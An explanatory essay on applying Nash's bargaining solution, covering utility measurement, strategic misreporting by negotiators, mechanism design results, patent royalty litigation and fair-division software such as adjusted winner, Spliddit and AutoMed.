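Even perfectly accurate points may not be the utilities that Nash's solution needs. Wakker and Deneffe note that the numbers people assign directly are not guaranteed to match the utilities inferred from their choices between lotteries. In the recording negotiation, the correct package is worth 76 points to the company and 84 to the musician. Another package is worth 81 and 77, which gives a lower product. But if the musician is cautious and her utility is the square root of her points, the second package has the higher product, 711 against 697.

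### When there is no number to find

A party may not have a settled utility function for the arbitrator to measure. Many psychologists think that people often work out their preferences while answering, especially when the choice is unfamiliar, and call such preferences constructed. A parent who has never thought about trading a weekend with her children for a share of a pension may have no settled answer before someone asks. *Bias in Utility Assessments* (1989) reports that showing people a number before they answered could change both the size and the direction of the bias in their answers.

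Decision analysts don't necessarily see inconsistent answers as a failure. Wakker and Deneffe want their method to "construct a rational and truly representative utility", and they expect the analyst and client to resolve any inconsistencies together. This is sensible when someone is choosing a pension for himself, but in a dispute every correction moves money between the parties. If Jack's two answers imply $43.10 and $35.80, deciding which he really meant shifts $7.30 between him and Bill.

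The arbitrator can also score only the options that somebody has listed. The parents in our example might agree to take turns living in the house while the children stay there, but only if one parent thinks of it. If a new option is better than all the others on its issue, it changes what a score of 100 means, so the weight of that issue has to change too.

An organisation may not have consistent preferences even if all its members do. Suppose a third of a union's members rank wages first, then shorter hours, then pensions. Another third rank hours first, then pensions, then wages, and the rest rank pensions first, then wages, then hours. A two-thirds majority prefers wages to hours, another prefers hours to pensions, and another prefers pensions to wages. These majority preferences form a cycle, which violates Nash's second assumption. The union's leaders can still fill in a score sheet,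 but the scores will reflect how they chose to weigh the members against each other. The American column for the Panama Canal has the same weakness. In 1974 the two governments agreed on principles for a new treaty, but opposition from Republican senators helped to delay it, and those senators would presumably have divided the 100 points differently.

Some people refuse to trade certain things at all. Suppose a father would like the house but won't accept any risk of losing contact with his children to get it. The arbitrator describes a gamble in which he either gets both or loses the children, and asks what chance of getting both would make it as good to him as having the children without the house. He says only certainty would. The standard gamble then gives the same utility to having the children with or without the house, although he prefers to have both. Nash's fourth assumption rules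 out such preferences. The father may not mean his answer literally, since he probably accepts a small risk to his children when he drives them places they don't need to go. But he may be refusing to treat them as something to bargain with, and asking about a smaller risk won't change that.

Kersten and Noronha (1997), in *Rational Agents, Contract Curves, and Inefficient Compromises*, describe a simplified pay negotiation in which a party cares about more than the final terms. A union and a company are negotiating salaries and the number of widgets workers must make to earn a bonus. The union's analyst recommends a deal that could turn out to be efficient. The chief negotiator prefers another offer that the union likes equally well, because it includes a visible concession and leaves room to move later. The analyst proposes adding these considerations to the utility function, but the union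 rejects this as too complicated. Kersten and Noronha conclude that trying to measure everything relevant is often fruitless.

### What rough numbers can do

Decision analysts can reply that they don't need to measure everything, and Kersten and Noronha's own example supports them. The union is equally happy with a salary of $5,100 and a threshold of 1,200 widgets, or $5,200 and 1,800 widgets. Its analyst doesn't know the company's preferences, but he is confident that the company would pay between $300 and $3,000 more in salary for every 1,000 widgets added to the threshold. The extra 600 widgets are therefore worth at least $180 to the company, and the union asks only $100 for them. The analyst can conclude that the first deal is inefficient without drawing the company's utility curve.

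Some large errors in measuring what Bill wants would not change Nash's barter deal between Bill and Jack. Bill's value for the knife is 6, but the solution would be the same for any value from 4 to 14. The solution is more sensitive to his value for the ball. If that value rose from 2 to more than 2⅓, the solution would give him some chance of keeping the ball. An arbitrator could therefore start with rough numbers for everything and question Bill closely only about the ball.

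People's scores may be steady enough to use in measuring what they want from a settlement. *Estimating Utility Functions in the Presence of Response Error* (1987) reports a study in which people judged air pollution policies by their cost and by the illness and deaths they would allow. Their direct judgments were quite reliable and changed little over two weeks. This doesn't show that the judgments were accurate, because people could have repeated the same mistakes.

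Negotiations over several issues also leave plenty of room for improvement. In Roth and Malouf's games, where people only had to divide chips, nearly all the agreements were efficient. But Kersten and Noronha cite an experiment in which only 10 per cent of 90 pairs reached an efficient deal. Someone with a rough idea of which side cared more about each issue could have helped most of the other pairs.

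Rough numbers are much less useful for deciding how to share the gains. When Bill and Jack divide $100, they already know every efficient deal, so Jack's answers to the arbitrator can only change how much each of them gets. An error of $10 in one answer shifts more than $6 from one to the other.

One way around this is to let the parties reach their own agreement first, then use their scores to look for one that both would prefer. Raiffa called the result a post-settlement settlement, and Inspire offers its users something similar. If the scores are wrong, either side can turn down the new package and keep the old one. Kersten and Noronha describe experiments in which students turned down the new package even though it was better for both sides by their own scores. The students may have distrusted the suggestion, or the scores may have left out something they wanted.

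## What do the parties gain by misreporting their preferences?

Nash's solution gives Jack about $43 if he tells the arbitrator that a coin toss for $100 is worth $40 to him, and $50 if he says it is worth $50. Jack can work this out before he answers, and the arbitrator cannot tell which answer is true. Applying the solution to whatever the parties report therefore gives each of them a reason to lie, in addition to the honest measurement errors the arbitrator already has to deal with.

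### Ann and Bob

Suppose Ann and Bob have two items to divide and get nothing without a deal. They can split either item, and a fraction of an item is worth that fraction of its value. Ann values the items at 60 and 40, and Bob values them at 20 and 80. If both report honestly, Nash's solution gives Ann the first item and Bob the second, for utilities of 60 and 80.

Now suppose Ann reports 30 and 70. If the arbitrator gives her the first item and a share s of the second, the product of the reported gains is

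(30 + 70s) × 80(1 − s),

which is highest when s is 2/7. So Ann now gets two sevenths of the second item as well as the first. Her true utility rises to about 71.4, and Bob's falls to about 57.1.

Scale invariance doesn't prevent this, because Ann's lie changed the value of one item relative to the other. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution has the same weakness. It would give each of them 66.7 if both were honest, but the same lie would give Ann 73.3 and Bob 53.3.

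Bob can lie too. If he reports 55 and 45 while Ann is honest, he gets the second item and one eleventh of the first.

| Ann reports | Bob reports | Ann's true utility | Bob's true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 40 | 20 and 80 | 60 | 80 |
| 30 and 70 | 20 and 80 | 71.4 | 57.1 |
| 60 and 40 | 55 and 45 | 54.5 | 81.8 |
| 30 and 70 | 55 and 45 | 40 | 20 |

When both parties lie, each gets the item they value less. Both would do much better if both were honest, but each would prefer to be the only one lying.

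Midpoint domination guarantees an honest person at least half of their largest possible gain, so an honest Bob always gets at least 50. Ann's best lie against him is to copy his values almost exactly. By reporting just over 20 and just under 80, she gets almost 75. If she reports 10 and 90 instead, the arbitrator concludes that she values the second item more than Bob does. She then gets five eighths of it and none of the first, which is worth only 25 to her.

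### Overstated fallbacks

The parties can also lie about what they would have without a deal. Suppose Bill and Jack are dividing $100, both value money linearly, and neither would get anything without a deal. Jack gets 50 cents more for each dollar he adds to his claimed fallback, as long as the arbitrator believes him and an agreement still looks possible.

| Bill claims | Jack claims | Bill gets | Jack gets |
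|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $50 | $50 |
| $0 | $60 | $20 | $80 |
| $30 | $30 | $50 | $50 |
| $40 | $60 | $40 | $60 |
| $60 | $60 | nothing | nothing |

In the last row, the claims add up to $120. No agreement looks possible, although almost any division of the $100 would leave both men better off.

When the claims add up to exactly $100, neither man can gain by changing his claim alone, and the man who claims more gets more. The arbitrator has in effect recreated Nash's game of simultaneous demands.

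### When both people lie well

Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, studied how two people might lie about their preferences when dividing a single good, such as money. Everyone knows that both want more of it, so they can lie only about their attitudes to risk. Suppose the arbitrator applies Nash's solution and accepts only claims to be cautious or neutral about risk. Each person then does best by claiming to be neutral, whatever the other claims, and they split the good equally, as Kıbrıs (2002) recounts in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*.

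If Jack's true utility is the square root of his share and Bill values money linearly, Jack gets $33.33 of $100 by reporting honestly. By claiming to value money linearly too, he avoids the penalty for caution and gets $50. Linear utility is the limit of what either can claim, so Bill can't gain by lying.

An arbitrator can impose that limit on reports, but people who negotiate without an arbitrator may also pretend to enjoy risk. Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, allows such claims and assumes that a coin toss decides the outcome if the reports produce a graph that isn't convex. Suppose Jack is honest and Bill reports a utility of 1 − √(1 − x) for a share x. Jack's utility is √(1 − x), so the two utilities always add up to 1. The graph is a straight line, and Nash's solution gives each man a reported utility of ½, which means $75 for Bill and $25 for Jack.

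Gómez finds that any efficient division can be an equilibrium if both people like it at least as much as the coin toss. For Bill and Jack, these are the divisions that give Jack between $25 and $50. Whoever commits to a report first can choose the division he likes best within this range.

With several goods, people can also lie about which goods they prefer. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, assumes two people who must again claim to be cautious or neutral about risk, and who also report how they would like to break ties. For a class of solutions that includes those of Nash and of Kalai and Smorodinsky, the lying game has an equilibrium in which both people get what they would buy in a market if they had equal budgets, chose according to their true preferences, and faced prices that made supply equal demand.

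In one such market for Ann and Bob, both items have the same price and each person can afford one. Ann buys the first and Bob the second, which is also the division that honest reports would produce. They can reach the same result if both falsely report 50 and 50 and the arbitrator breaks the tie this way. Bob's report guarantees him shares that add up to at least one whole item, so Ann can get at most one item in total, and the best she can do is get all of the first.

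In another such market, the second item costs four times as much as the first. Ann buys all of the first item, and would buy more if she could, then spends the rest of her budget on three eighths of the second. This gives her 75 and Bob 50. In the corresponding equilibrium of the lying game, Bob is honest and Ann reports the same preferences as he does. At the other extreme, an equilibrium gives Ann 50 and Bob 83.3.

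All these outcomes are efficient, so the lying that leads to them changes only who gets what. But Ann and Bob have to settle on the same equilibrium, and if they don't, they may end up with 40 and 20. The market result also doesn't cover every equilibrium. Gómez notes Sobel's example of others, in which people report curved utility functions.

### Making honesty the best policy

An arbitrator could instead choose a rule under which no party gains by misreporting. Such a rule is called incentive compatible. In most work on bargaining, this means that honesty is each party's best choice when they expect the other to be honest.

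Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, gives an example with one seller, one buyer and one object. The object is worth either $0 or $80 to the seller and either $20 or $100 to the buyer. Each knows only his own value and thinks the other's two values are equally likely. A mediator asks each for his value and recommends a price halfway between the two reported values whenever the buyer's is higher.

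| Seller's value | Buyer's value | Price at the midpoint | Price in Myerson's plan | Chance of a sale in Myerson's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $100 | $50 | $50 | 100% |
| $0 | $20 | $10 | $20 | 83.3% |
| $80 | $100 | $90 | $80 | 83.3% |
| $80 | $20 | no sale | no sale | 0% |

Under the midpoint rule, a seller who values the object at $0 expects to make $30 by being honest, the average of $50 from a buyer who values it at $100 and $10 from one who values it at $20. If he claims to value it at $80, he loses the sale to the $20 buyer but gets $90 from the $100 buyer, so he expects $45. A $100 buyer has the same reason to claim $20. In one equilibrium, $0 sellers and $100 buyers each lie 60 per cent of the time, and the average total gain is $20 when $35 is possible.

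Myerson's plan changes the prices and blocks one in six of the sales that bring the smaller gain. The $0 seller now expects $33.33 whether he is honest or claims $80, so he has no reason to lie. The average total gain is $33.33, close to the maximum.

For this to work, the mediator must turn down some deals that he knows would benefit both parties. If they expected him to relent, they would again gain by lying. He must also keep each party's report secret from the other. If a seller who values the item at $0 learned that the buyer had reported $100, he would claim to value it at $80, because a five-sixths chance of $80 is worth more than a certain $50.

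The search for the best procedure can be limited to those in which everyone is honest, because any result that people reach by lying in equilibrium can also be reached honestly. This is the revelation principle. A mediator could ask people for their true values, work out the lies they would have told under the original procedure, and carry out the result those lies would have produced. Nobody would gain by lying to the mediator, who already uses each person's best lie on their behalf.

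*Two-Person Bargaining Problems with Incomplete Information* (Myerson, 1984) used this approach to extend Nash's solution to people who don't know each other's preferences. The extended solution selects an incentive-compatible procedure instead of a single agreement. One of its three axioms is a version of independence of irrelevant alternatives. An arbitrator using it no longer has to know Jack's utilities in advance, but must still know which utilities Jack might have and how likely each is.

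### The price of private information

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that under quite general conditions, no procedure for trading an object leads to a sale every time the buyer values it more than the seller does. Each person knows his own value but knows only the range in which the other's lies. The two values are independent, and their ranges overlap, so neither person can be sure that a sale would benefit both. Both care only about their expected profit, either can refuse to take part, and no outsider contributes money.

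The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2007) illustrates the temptation to misreport with Erika, who may sell her piano to Peter. If she asks for slightly more than the piano is worth to her, she loses only the sales that would have brought her almost no gain, and she gets a better price in every other sale. Peter has the same reason to bid slightly less than the piano is worth to him.

An outsider could remove the temptation to misreport with a subsidy. Suppose Erika receives whatever Peter says the piano is worth to him, and Peter pays only what Erika says it is worth to her. Each person's report then affects whether the piano is sold but not the price that person receives or pays, so honesty is best for both. However, Erika and Peter each receive the whole gain from the sale, so the outsider has to contribute an amount equal to that gain. If both values are equally likely to be anywhere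 from $0 to $100, full efficiency would give Erika and Peter an average total gain of $16.67. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that the smallest average subsidy that could achieve full efficiency is also $16.67.

Without a subsidy, the best result in this case comes from a sealed-bid rule. The buyer and seller each write down a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson had found an equilibrium in which the seller asks for two thirds of his value plus $25 and the buyer bids two thirds of his value plus $8.33.

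| Seller's value | Buyer's value | Seller asks | Buyer bids | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $60 | $51.67 | $48.33 | no sale |
| $40 | $70 | $51.67 | $55.00 | sale at $53.33 |
| $10 | $90 | $31.67 | $68.33 | sale at $50.00 |

They trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least $25, a quarter of the range. This prevents 44 per cent of the beneficial sales, but those sales offered the smallest gains, so the rule still captures about 84 per cent of the possible gain. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no procedure can do better here. The rule also has worse equilibria, some with very few sales.

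An arbitrator may avoid this loss if he can compel people to take part. Myerson and Satterthwaite cite an earlier procedure by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet that gives people reason to report honestly and reaches an efficient outcome without a subsidy, but some people would expect to lose by joining it. A court could use such a procedure because it can require those people to take part, but they would walk out of a mediation.

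The loss also depends on who owns what at the start. Lu and Wang (2026), in *An extension of the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem*, recall a 1987 result by Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer that full efficiency is possible if the two people start with roughly equal shares of the object. Neither then knows whether he will end up buying or selling, so he can't tell whether to exaggerate its value or play it down. Lu and Wang add a case where two people share a river and either can have too much water. An upstream owner who exaggerates how much water he needs may be left with more than he wants. Lu and Wang show that efficient trade is possible in this case if and only if the upstream owner starts with sufficiently more water than his neighbour downstream.

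### Shading when honesty is best

*Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* (Parco and Murphy, 2012) tested whether people tell the truth when it pays. Twenty students played buyers and 20 played sellers, for 50 rounds with changing, anonymous partners. Sellers' values ran from 0 to 100 and buyers' from 0 to 200. The experimenters paid the same kind of subsidy as in Erika's case. When two players made a deal, the buyer earned his own value minus the seller's offer, and the seller earned the buyer's offer minus the seller's own value. In the instructions, the experimenters gave players these formulas and told them that their own offers could affect only whether there was a deal.

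| | No subsidy | Subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers' offers equal to their values | 9.7% | 30.9% |
| Buyers' offers clearly below their values | 67.9% | 44.9% |
| Sellers' offers equal to their values | 2.5% | 22.2% |
| Sellers' offers clearly above their values | 81.2% | 40.5% |
| Rounds that ended in a deal | 54.4% | 67.7% |

If everyone had made honest offers, about 76 per cent of rounds would have ended in deals. The sellers' behaviour is better evidence than the buyers', because a buyer who valued the object at more than 100 could safely lower his offer to 100. Sellers could not exaggerate safely, and doing so cost them money.

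Confusion explains some of the misreporting. In an earlier experiment by Parco and Amnon Rapoport, with the same payments and values, the instructions described the subsidy as a separate bonus, and only 60.4 per cent of rounds ended in a deal. Players also learned with practice. A typical seller with a value of 50 asked for about 64 in the first half of the new experiment and about 60 in the second, though many sellers were still asking for too much. People are used to bargaining where exaggeration helps, and an arbitrator may not persuade them that his procedure is different.

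### What limits lying

Ann's lie worked because she guessed Bob's values correctly. If Bob really valued the items at 40 and 60, her report of 30 and 70 would get her only five sixths of the second item, worth 33.3 to her, while an honest report would get her 60. If she thought this Bob and the original one were equally likely, she would do better on average by being honest than by telling that lie. But she could also report 45 and 55, which would get her 63.6 with either Bob. Not knowing Bob's values therefore gives her a reason to lie less, but only sometimes a reason to be honest.

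A false fallback can destroy the deal. Ann's lie about the two items doesn't carry this risk as long as Bob has nothing to fall back on, because he will accept 57.1 just as he would have accepted 80.

People who deal with each other repeatedly have more to lose from lying. If Ann and Bob divide similar items every year, Bob may notice that she keeps trying to swap her share of the second item for something else. He could retaliate by reporting 55 and 45, which would leave Ann 5.5 worse off each year if she reports honestly. After three years, she would have lost more than the 11.4 she gained from lying once. But repeated dealing can also make people less open, because if a union admits this year how little it could live on during a strike, the company will remember it next year.

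An arbitrator can check claims about fallbacks more effectively than claims about preferences. He can ask Jack to produce his $40 offer in writing and count any unproved offer as zero. This rule removes the gain from inventing an offer without hurting anyone who has a real one. A company's accounts can also show roughly what it would earn during a strike. But no document shows that Ann values the first item at 60 rather than 30, and asking her more questions won't expose a lie if she answers them all as someone with the false values would.

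## Where has the solution been used, and with what in place of measured utilities?

An arbitrator who can't measure the parties' utilities or trust their reports needs something simpler to put into Nash's formula. Economists and patent experts have used money, the inventors of procedures for dividing property have used points, and some negotiation software uses rankings.

### Estimating bargaining power from wages

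According to Peitler's *Rational Bargaining* (2023), applied economists commonly assume that bargaining ends at the Nash solution or its weighted version. They have used this assumption to model wages, contracts between suppliers and their business customers, and the prices insurers pay hospitals. In the simplest of these models, money replaces utility, and the weights account for anything else that affects the split.

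Suppose a worker produces $4,000 a month for a company and would have $2,000 a month without the job, while the company would earn nothing from the position if it stayed empty. If the worker's weight is β, the weighted solution is the wage w that maximises

(w − 2,000)^β × (4,000 − w)^(1−β),

which gives w = 2,000 + 2,000β. To find the wage, we would have to know β. Economists work in the other direction. If they see a wage of $2,600, they conclude that β is 0.3. With data on many companies, they can also look at how wages vary with output, because a β of 0.3 implies that an extra dollar of output raises the wage by 30 cents.

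In 2006, Pierre Cahuc, Fabien Postel-Vinay and Jean-Marc Robin estimated a more elaborate model of this kind from French data. They found that competition between employers raised wages more than bargaining did, and that workers with low or intermediate skills had no significant bargaining power.

A union can't use such an estimate to decide what wage would be fair, because the 0.3 comes from wages that workers have already accepted. It's also unclear what the 0.3 measures. If the worker could count on only $1,000 without the job, the same wage would imply a β of 0.53. The low estimate could also reflect the worker's caution rather than weak bargaining power. If the worker's utility from a gain of x dollars is x^(3/7), Nash's unweighted solution also gives $2,600.

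The model is more useful for forecasting the effect of a change in the disagreement point. Suppose an insurer earns $100 million a year if its customers can use both of a city's hospitals, $90 million if they can use only one, and $60 million if they can use neither. The hospitals have no costs, and all the bargaining weights are equal. Each hospital adds $10 million once the other has signed, so each gets $5 million. If the hospitals merge and bargain together, they add $40 million and get $20 million, twice their earlier total. In 2015, Gautam Gowrisankaran, Aviv Nevo and Robert Town used a model like this to study a hospital acquisition in Northern Virginia that US regulators had challenged, and concluded that the acquisition would have raised prices significantly.

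In Peitler's wage examples, economists use the solution to model wages, but no union or employer uses it to set them, so the examples don't show that it has settled actual labour disputes. Peitler suggests that arbitrators could treat Nash's axioms as standards for their own decisions. But the American Arbitration Association, which Peitler quotes, states that its arbitrators decide clearly in favour of one party in over 94.5 per cent of cases, so they can't often be dividing gains by a formula. Researchers also built a computer mediator for labour disputes, PERSUADER. *AutoMed* (Chalamish and Kraus, 2010) reports that PERSUADER dealt only with hypothetical negotiations, relied on past cases, and was never tested with people.

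### Half the profits from a patent

Nash's solution has had a more direct role in American patent trials. A company that infringes a patent owes the owner at least a reasonable royalty. Courts usually estimate the royalty by asking what the two sides would have agreed to if they had negotiated just before the infringement began. Some expert witnesses used Nash's solution to solve this bargaining problem.

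Roy Weinstein testified for VirnetX in a case about FaceTime, Apple's video-calling feature. He first estimated the extra profit Apple made from FaceTime, using the front-facing camera as a stand-in for the feature. He cited Nash for the assumption that the two companies would split this profit equally, then lowered VirnetX's share to 45 per cent because Apple had more bargaining power. The result was $588 million. In a second calculation, he used a customer survey to argue that Apple would have lost 18 per cent of its device sales without FaceTime. VirnetX's 45 per cent of the profit on those sales came to $606 million. The jury awarded VirnetX $368 million.

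The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for US patent cases, threw out the award in *VirnetX, Inc. v. Cisco Systems, Inc* (2014), partly for other errors. It held that Nash's theorem proves an equal split only from certain premises, and that anyone who relies on it must show that those premises fit the case, which VirnetX's damages expert, Weinstein, had not done. EI's *Federal Circuit Again Scrutinizes Reasonable Royalties in Patent Damages* lists two of Nash's idealisations, full knowledge and equal bargaining skill, among the premises.

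An equal split of the money also requires both sides to value money linearly, and there was reason to doubt this. Apple argued elsewhere in the appeal that VirnetX had been in a much weaker financial position in 2009, the assumed date of the negotiation, than in 2012. A company short of money may be more afraid of losing a deal, and Nash's solution would then give it less than half. Weinstein's reduction from 50 to 45 per cent went in the right direction, but he gave no calculation to support it.

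The court also rejected starting from 50 per cent and adjusting for the facts, because jurors might hesitate to move far from that figure. It had already rejected a rule of thumb that gave patent owners 25 per cent of the profits. It thought Nash's approach was better than that rule in one respect, since it divides only the extra profit from using the patent instead of the whole profit on the product.

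Trial judges had disagreed about this before 2014. In *Oracle v. Google* (2011), Judge William Alsup excluded a Nash-based opinion for presenting "a fifty-percent assumption in an impenetrable façade of mathematics". JD Supra's *Intellectual Property Bulletin* quotes his remark that it was "no wonder that a patent plaintiff would love" a method that gives the owner half the surplus. In 2012, another judge in the same district let Weinstein use the solution, but only to check a royalty he had calculated by the usual method, which considers fifteen factors such as existing licences.

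The VirnetX ruling left experts free to use the solution if they could show that it fitted the facts, which has proved difficult. Stoll (2021) describes *Bayer HealthCare LLC v. Baxalta Inc*, which concerned a patent on a treatment for haemophilia. Bayer's expert calculated a royalty of between 5.1 and 42.4 per cent and used Nash's solution to recommend the midpoint, 23.75 per cent. The trial court excluded the midpoint. Paul, Kacedon and Renison (2019), in *Expert Opinions on Reasonable Royalties Must Have a Basis for Comparison*, explain that the expert had analysed the ends of the range in detail but had only assumed that the parties had equal bargaining power. He relied on a document about the disputed drug, but the court was not satisfied that it was even an agreement about the drug.

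The law firm Fitch Even recounts that the expert then gave the jury only the range, and the jurors chose 17.78 per cent. Comparative Patent Remedies (2021), a law blog, reports that the Federal Circuit upheld the damages. The jury's figure is about a third of the way up the range, which matches a weighted Nash solution that gives Bayer a weight of 0.34. The court had excluded a poorly supported weight of 0.5, but nobody had to explain the weight implied by the jury's figure.

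*Resolving Bargaining Range Indeterminacy in Patent Damages After VirnetX* (2021) proposes using Rubinstein's model of alternating offers to choose a starting point, because an expert can tie at least part of the model to the companies' circumstances. For example, an expert might measure each company's patience by the return it needs on its money. If the patent owner needs 15 per cent a year and the infringer 10 per cent, the more patient infringer gets 60 per cent of the gain and the owner 40 per cent. Using these returns replaces an assumption with figures an opponent can check, although real companies may not bargain by taking turns.

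The size of the gain can matter far more than how it is split. In *Gamon Plus, Inc. v. The Campbell's Company* (Alexakis, 2025), a dispute over racks for displaying soup cans, a federal judge again excluded Weinstein's testimony. Weinstein did not rely on an equal split this time. He had calculated that the racks brought Campbell $219 million in extra soup profits and that the company should pay the patent owner $143.7 million or $188.2 million, depending on the method. Campbell's expert started from sales of the racks themselves and arrived at no more than $7.8 million. The judge held that Weinstein should not have based the royalty on soup sales.

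### Dividing property with points

In patent cases the parties divide only money. Points are more useful when people have several things to divide and want them to different degrees. Steven Brams and Alan Taylor published a procedure called adjusted winner in the 1990s, in which each party spreads 100 points over the items. Suppose Ann and Bob are divorcing and have four things to divide.

| Item | Ann's points | Bob's points | Goes first to |
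|---|---|---|---|
| house | 50 | 30 | Ann |
| cottage | 30 | 10 | Ann |
| pension | 15 | 40 | Bob |
| car | 5 | 20 | Bob |

Each item goes first to the person who gave it more points, which gives Ann 80 points and Bob 60. Ann is ahead, so she must give something up, starting with the item where the ratio of her points to Bob's is lowest. This is the house, at 50 to 30. If she gives up a fraction t of it, she has 80 − 50t points and Bob has 60 + 30t. The totals are equal when t is ¼, at 67.5 each. Ann could buy out Bob's quarter, or they could sell the house and share the proceeds.

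Adjusted winner splits at most one item. Brams and Taylor proved that, if the points are accurate, the result is efficient and neither person would rather have the other's share. As with Nash's solution, someone who can guess the other's points may gain by misreporting their own.

Adjusted winner equalises the two totals, while Nash's solution maximises their product. If failing to agree is worth zero points to each person, adjusted winner gives the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, because 100 points is the most each could get. Nash's solution would leave Ann with the whole house, because giving up a quarter of it would lower her total by 15.6 per cent and raise Bob's by only 12.5 per cent.

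Bob might prefer adjusted winner because it makes them equal, though only in the sense that each gets 67.5 per cent of what they could have hoped for. Each has 100 points even if Ann cares little about any of these things and Bob cares a great deal about all of them.

### Spliddit and the product rule

Ariel Procaccia and Jonathan Goldman launched the website Spliddit in 2014 to let anyone use fair-division methods for free. Each person spread 1,000 points over the goods being divided. The website later began choosing the division with the highest product of everyone's point totals, where a person's total is the points they gave to the goods they receive.

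*The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare* (2016), by Ioannis Caragiannis and colleagues, describes a user's complaint about Spliddit's earlier method. The user had entered three people and five goods, with everyone giving each good 200 points. Spliddit gave three goods to one person and one to each of the others. The product of those totals is 600 × 200 × 200, or 24 million. If two people get two goods each and the third gets one, the product is 400 × 400 × 200, or 32 million. The new rule picks the division with the largest product, so it gives the more even division.

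When goods can't be split, no method can always prevent envy. If two people want the same painting, the one who doesn't get it will envy the other. Caragiannis and colleagues proved that, under the product rule, nobody would envy another person if we removed one suitably chosen good from that other person's share. The division is also efficient.

The proof for any two people, say Carol and Dan, is short. Suppose Carol values her own goods at U points and Dan's at V, and that both numbers are positive. We take from Dan the good that costs him the fewest points for each point it gives Carol, and hand it to her. If she values it at x, her total is multiplied by 1 + x/U. Dan keeps at least the fraction 1 − x/V of his total, because no other good in his share would cost him less per point of hers. The product therefore rises if

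(1 + x/U)(1 − x/V) > 1,

which simplifies to V − x > U. But no change can raise the product when it is already at its highest, so V − x is at most U. This means that Carol would not envy Dan's share without that good.

The guarantee can be weak. If two sisters inherit a house and a lamp, the rule gives one the house and the other the lamp. This meets the guarantee because the sister with the lamp would have nothing to envy if we removed the house, but she still receives much less.

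The product rule is scale invariant, so people don't all have to spend the same number of points. Adjusted winner requires equal totals because it compares Ann's points directly with Bob's.

Both methods suit an inheritance or a couple's possessions, where people can agree on a list of things and the value of one doesn't depend on who gets another. They don't suit parents who want the house only if the children live there, since adding up points would then give the wrong total. They also don't help in a pay dispute over a single sum, because both sides would put all their points on the money and adjusted winner would split it in half. Neither method applies to a quarrel about who caused an accident, because there are no items to divide.

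The two methods also treat failure to agree as worth nothing to everyone. A divorcing couple who can't agree would normally get a court judgment, and one of them may expect to do well from it. To apply Nash's solution properly, we would have to score that judgment for each person and subtract the score from their total. Brams and Taylor applied adjusted winner to the 1978 Camp David talks between Egypt and Israel, but they did so long after the talks and assigned the points themselves.

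### Software for negotiators

Negotiation software lets people exchange offers and helps them compare complete packages. Inspire, the practice system whose users score their own preferences, is the best documented. Vetschera counted 1,626 agreements (72.3 per cent) in 2,250 negotiations where both sides took part. The users' scores considerably influenced the terms they agreed. But Vetschera had no comparison group without the software, so we can't tell from these figures whether the software helped.

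Arvind Rangaswamy and Richard Shell did make that comparison for their program, Negotiation Assistant, in 1997. They used a simulated sale in which both sides could gain by giving way on the issues they cared about less. About 43 per cent of pairs who used the program reached such a deal, compared with about 11 per cent of pairs who negotiated face to face or by email.

Joint Gains, a program that Raimo Hämäläinen and colleagues developed in Finland, needs less information. The two parties start from a tentative settlement on issues that can vary continuously, such as a price and a delivery date. Each says which small changes they would like most, and the program finds a direction of change that benefits both. They then say how far they would like to go in that direction, move to the nearer of the two points, and repeat until no change helps both. Nobody has to supply a complete utility function,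 but the final agreement depends on where the parties started and may not be the Nash solution.

### Ranking instead of scoring

Chalamish and Kraus think people find it hard to put exact numbers on outcomes, especially when lives or prison sentences are at stake. With their automated mediator, AutoMed, each party only has to rank the issues by importance and the options within each issue.

AutoMed still needs numbers, so it makes them up from the rankings. In one example, a job candidate gives salary an importance of 5, pension and promotion 3 each, a company car 2 and working hours 1. The possible salaries are 7,000, 12,000 and 20,000. AutoMed treats the options on each issue as equally far apart, so the middle salary scores 2.5. A package with the middle salary, the best pension, the best promotion terms, no car and a seven-hour day then scores 9.17. Another, with the top salary, the middle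 pension, the best promotion terms, no car and the longest hours, scores 9.5. (Chalamish and Kraus give it 8, apparently because they counted the middle pension as zero.) A candidate who badly needs more than 7,000 might value the middle salary four fifths as much as the top one. The first package would then score 10.67 and beat the second, even though the candidate's rankings were the same.

AutoMed uses these scores to rank all possible agreements for each party from best to worst. It then proposes the agreement with the best combined rank, provided both parties prefer it to no deal. If several tie, it chooses the one whose two ranks are closest.

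Chalamish and Kraus describe AutoMed's proposals as "in fact, Nash bargaining solutions", but they only check loose versions of a few properties, such as efficiency and symmetry. AutoMed's rule for choosing proposals breaks independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose there are five efficient agreements, ordered from A, the best for one party, to E, the best for the other. AutoMed would propose C. If D and E became impossible, it would propose B, even though C was still available.

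This matters because AutoMed looks for a compromise between the parties' latest offers. If one side concedes and the other doesn't, the middle of the remaining range moves towards the stubborn side. Chalamish and Kraus acknowledged the problem and planned to correct it.

They ran two experiments with students. In the first, 24 pairs discussed the terms of a job, and then one person in each pair recorded their preferences by assigning points and the other by ranking. Ranking took 3 minutes 32 seconds on average, and assigning points took 5 minutes 6 seconds. The students who ranked also found the task easier and thought they had been slightly more accurate, but nobody tested whether they had been.

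In the second experiment, pairs represented Britain and Zimbabwe in talks about a tobacco treaty with 432 possible versions.

| | With AutoMed | Without AutoMed |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 21 | 20 |
| Pairs that reached a full agreement | 21 | 15 |
| Average time taken, in two-minute periods | 5.9 | 8.55 |
| Average satisfaction, out of 10 | 7.3 | 6.6 |

Seven of the 21 agreements were AutoMed's own proposals. The results suggest that a mediator can help without knowing exact utilities. But the experimenters had told the students what to want and entered the rankings themselves, so AutoMed did not have to find out anyone's preferences.

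### Improving a deal after signing it

Like Inspire, Negotiation Assistant can suggest what Raiffa called a post-settlement settlement, a better deal that replaces the signed one only if both parties accept it. AutoMed does the same using its rankings.

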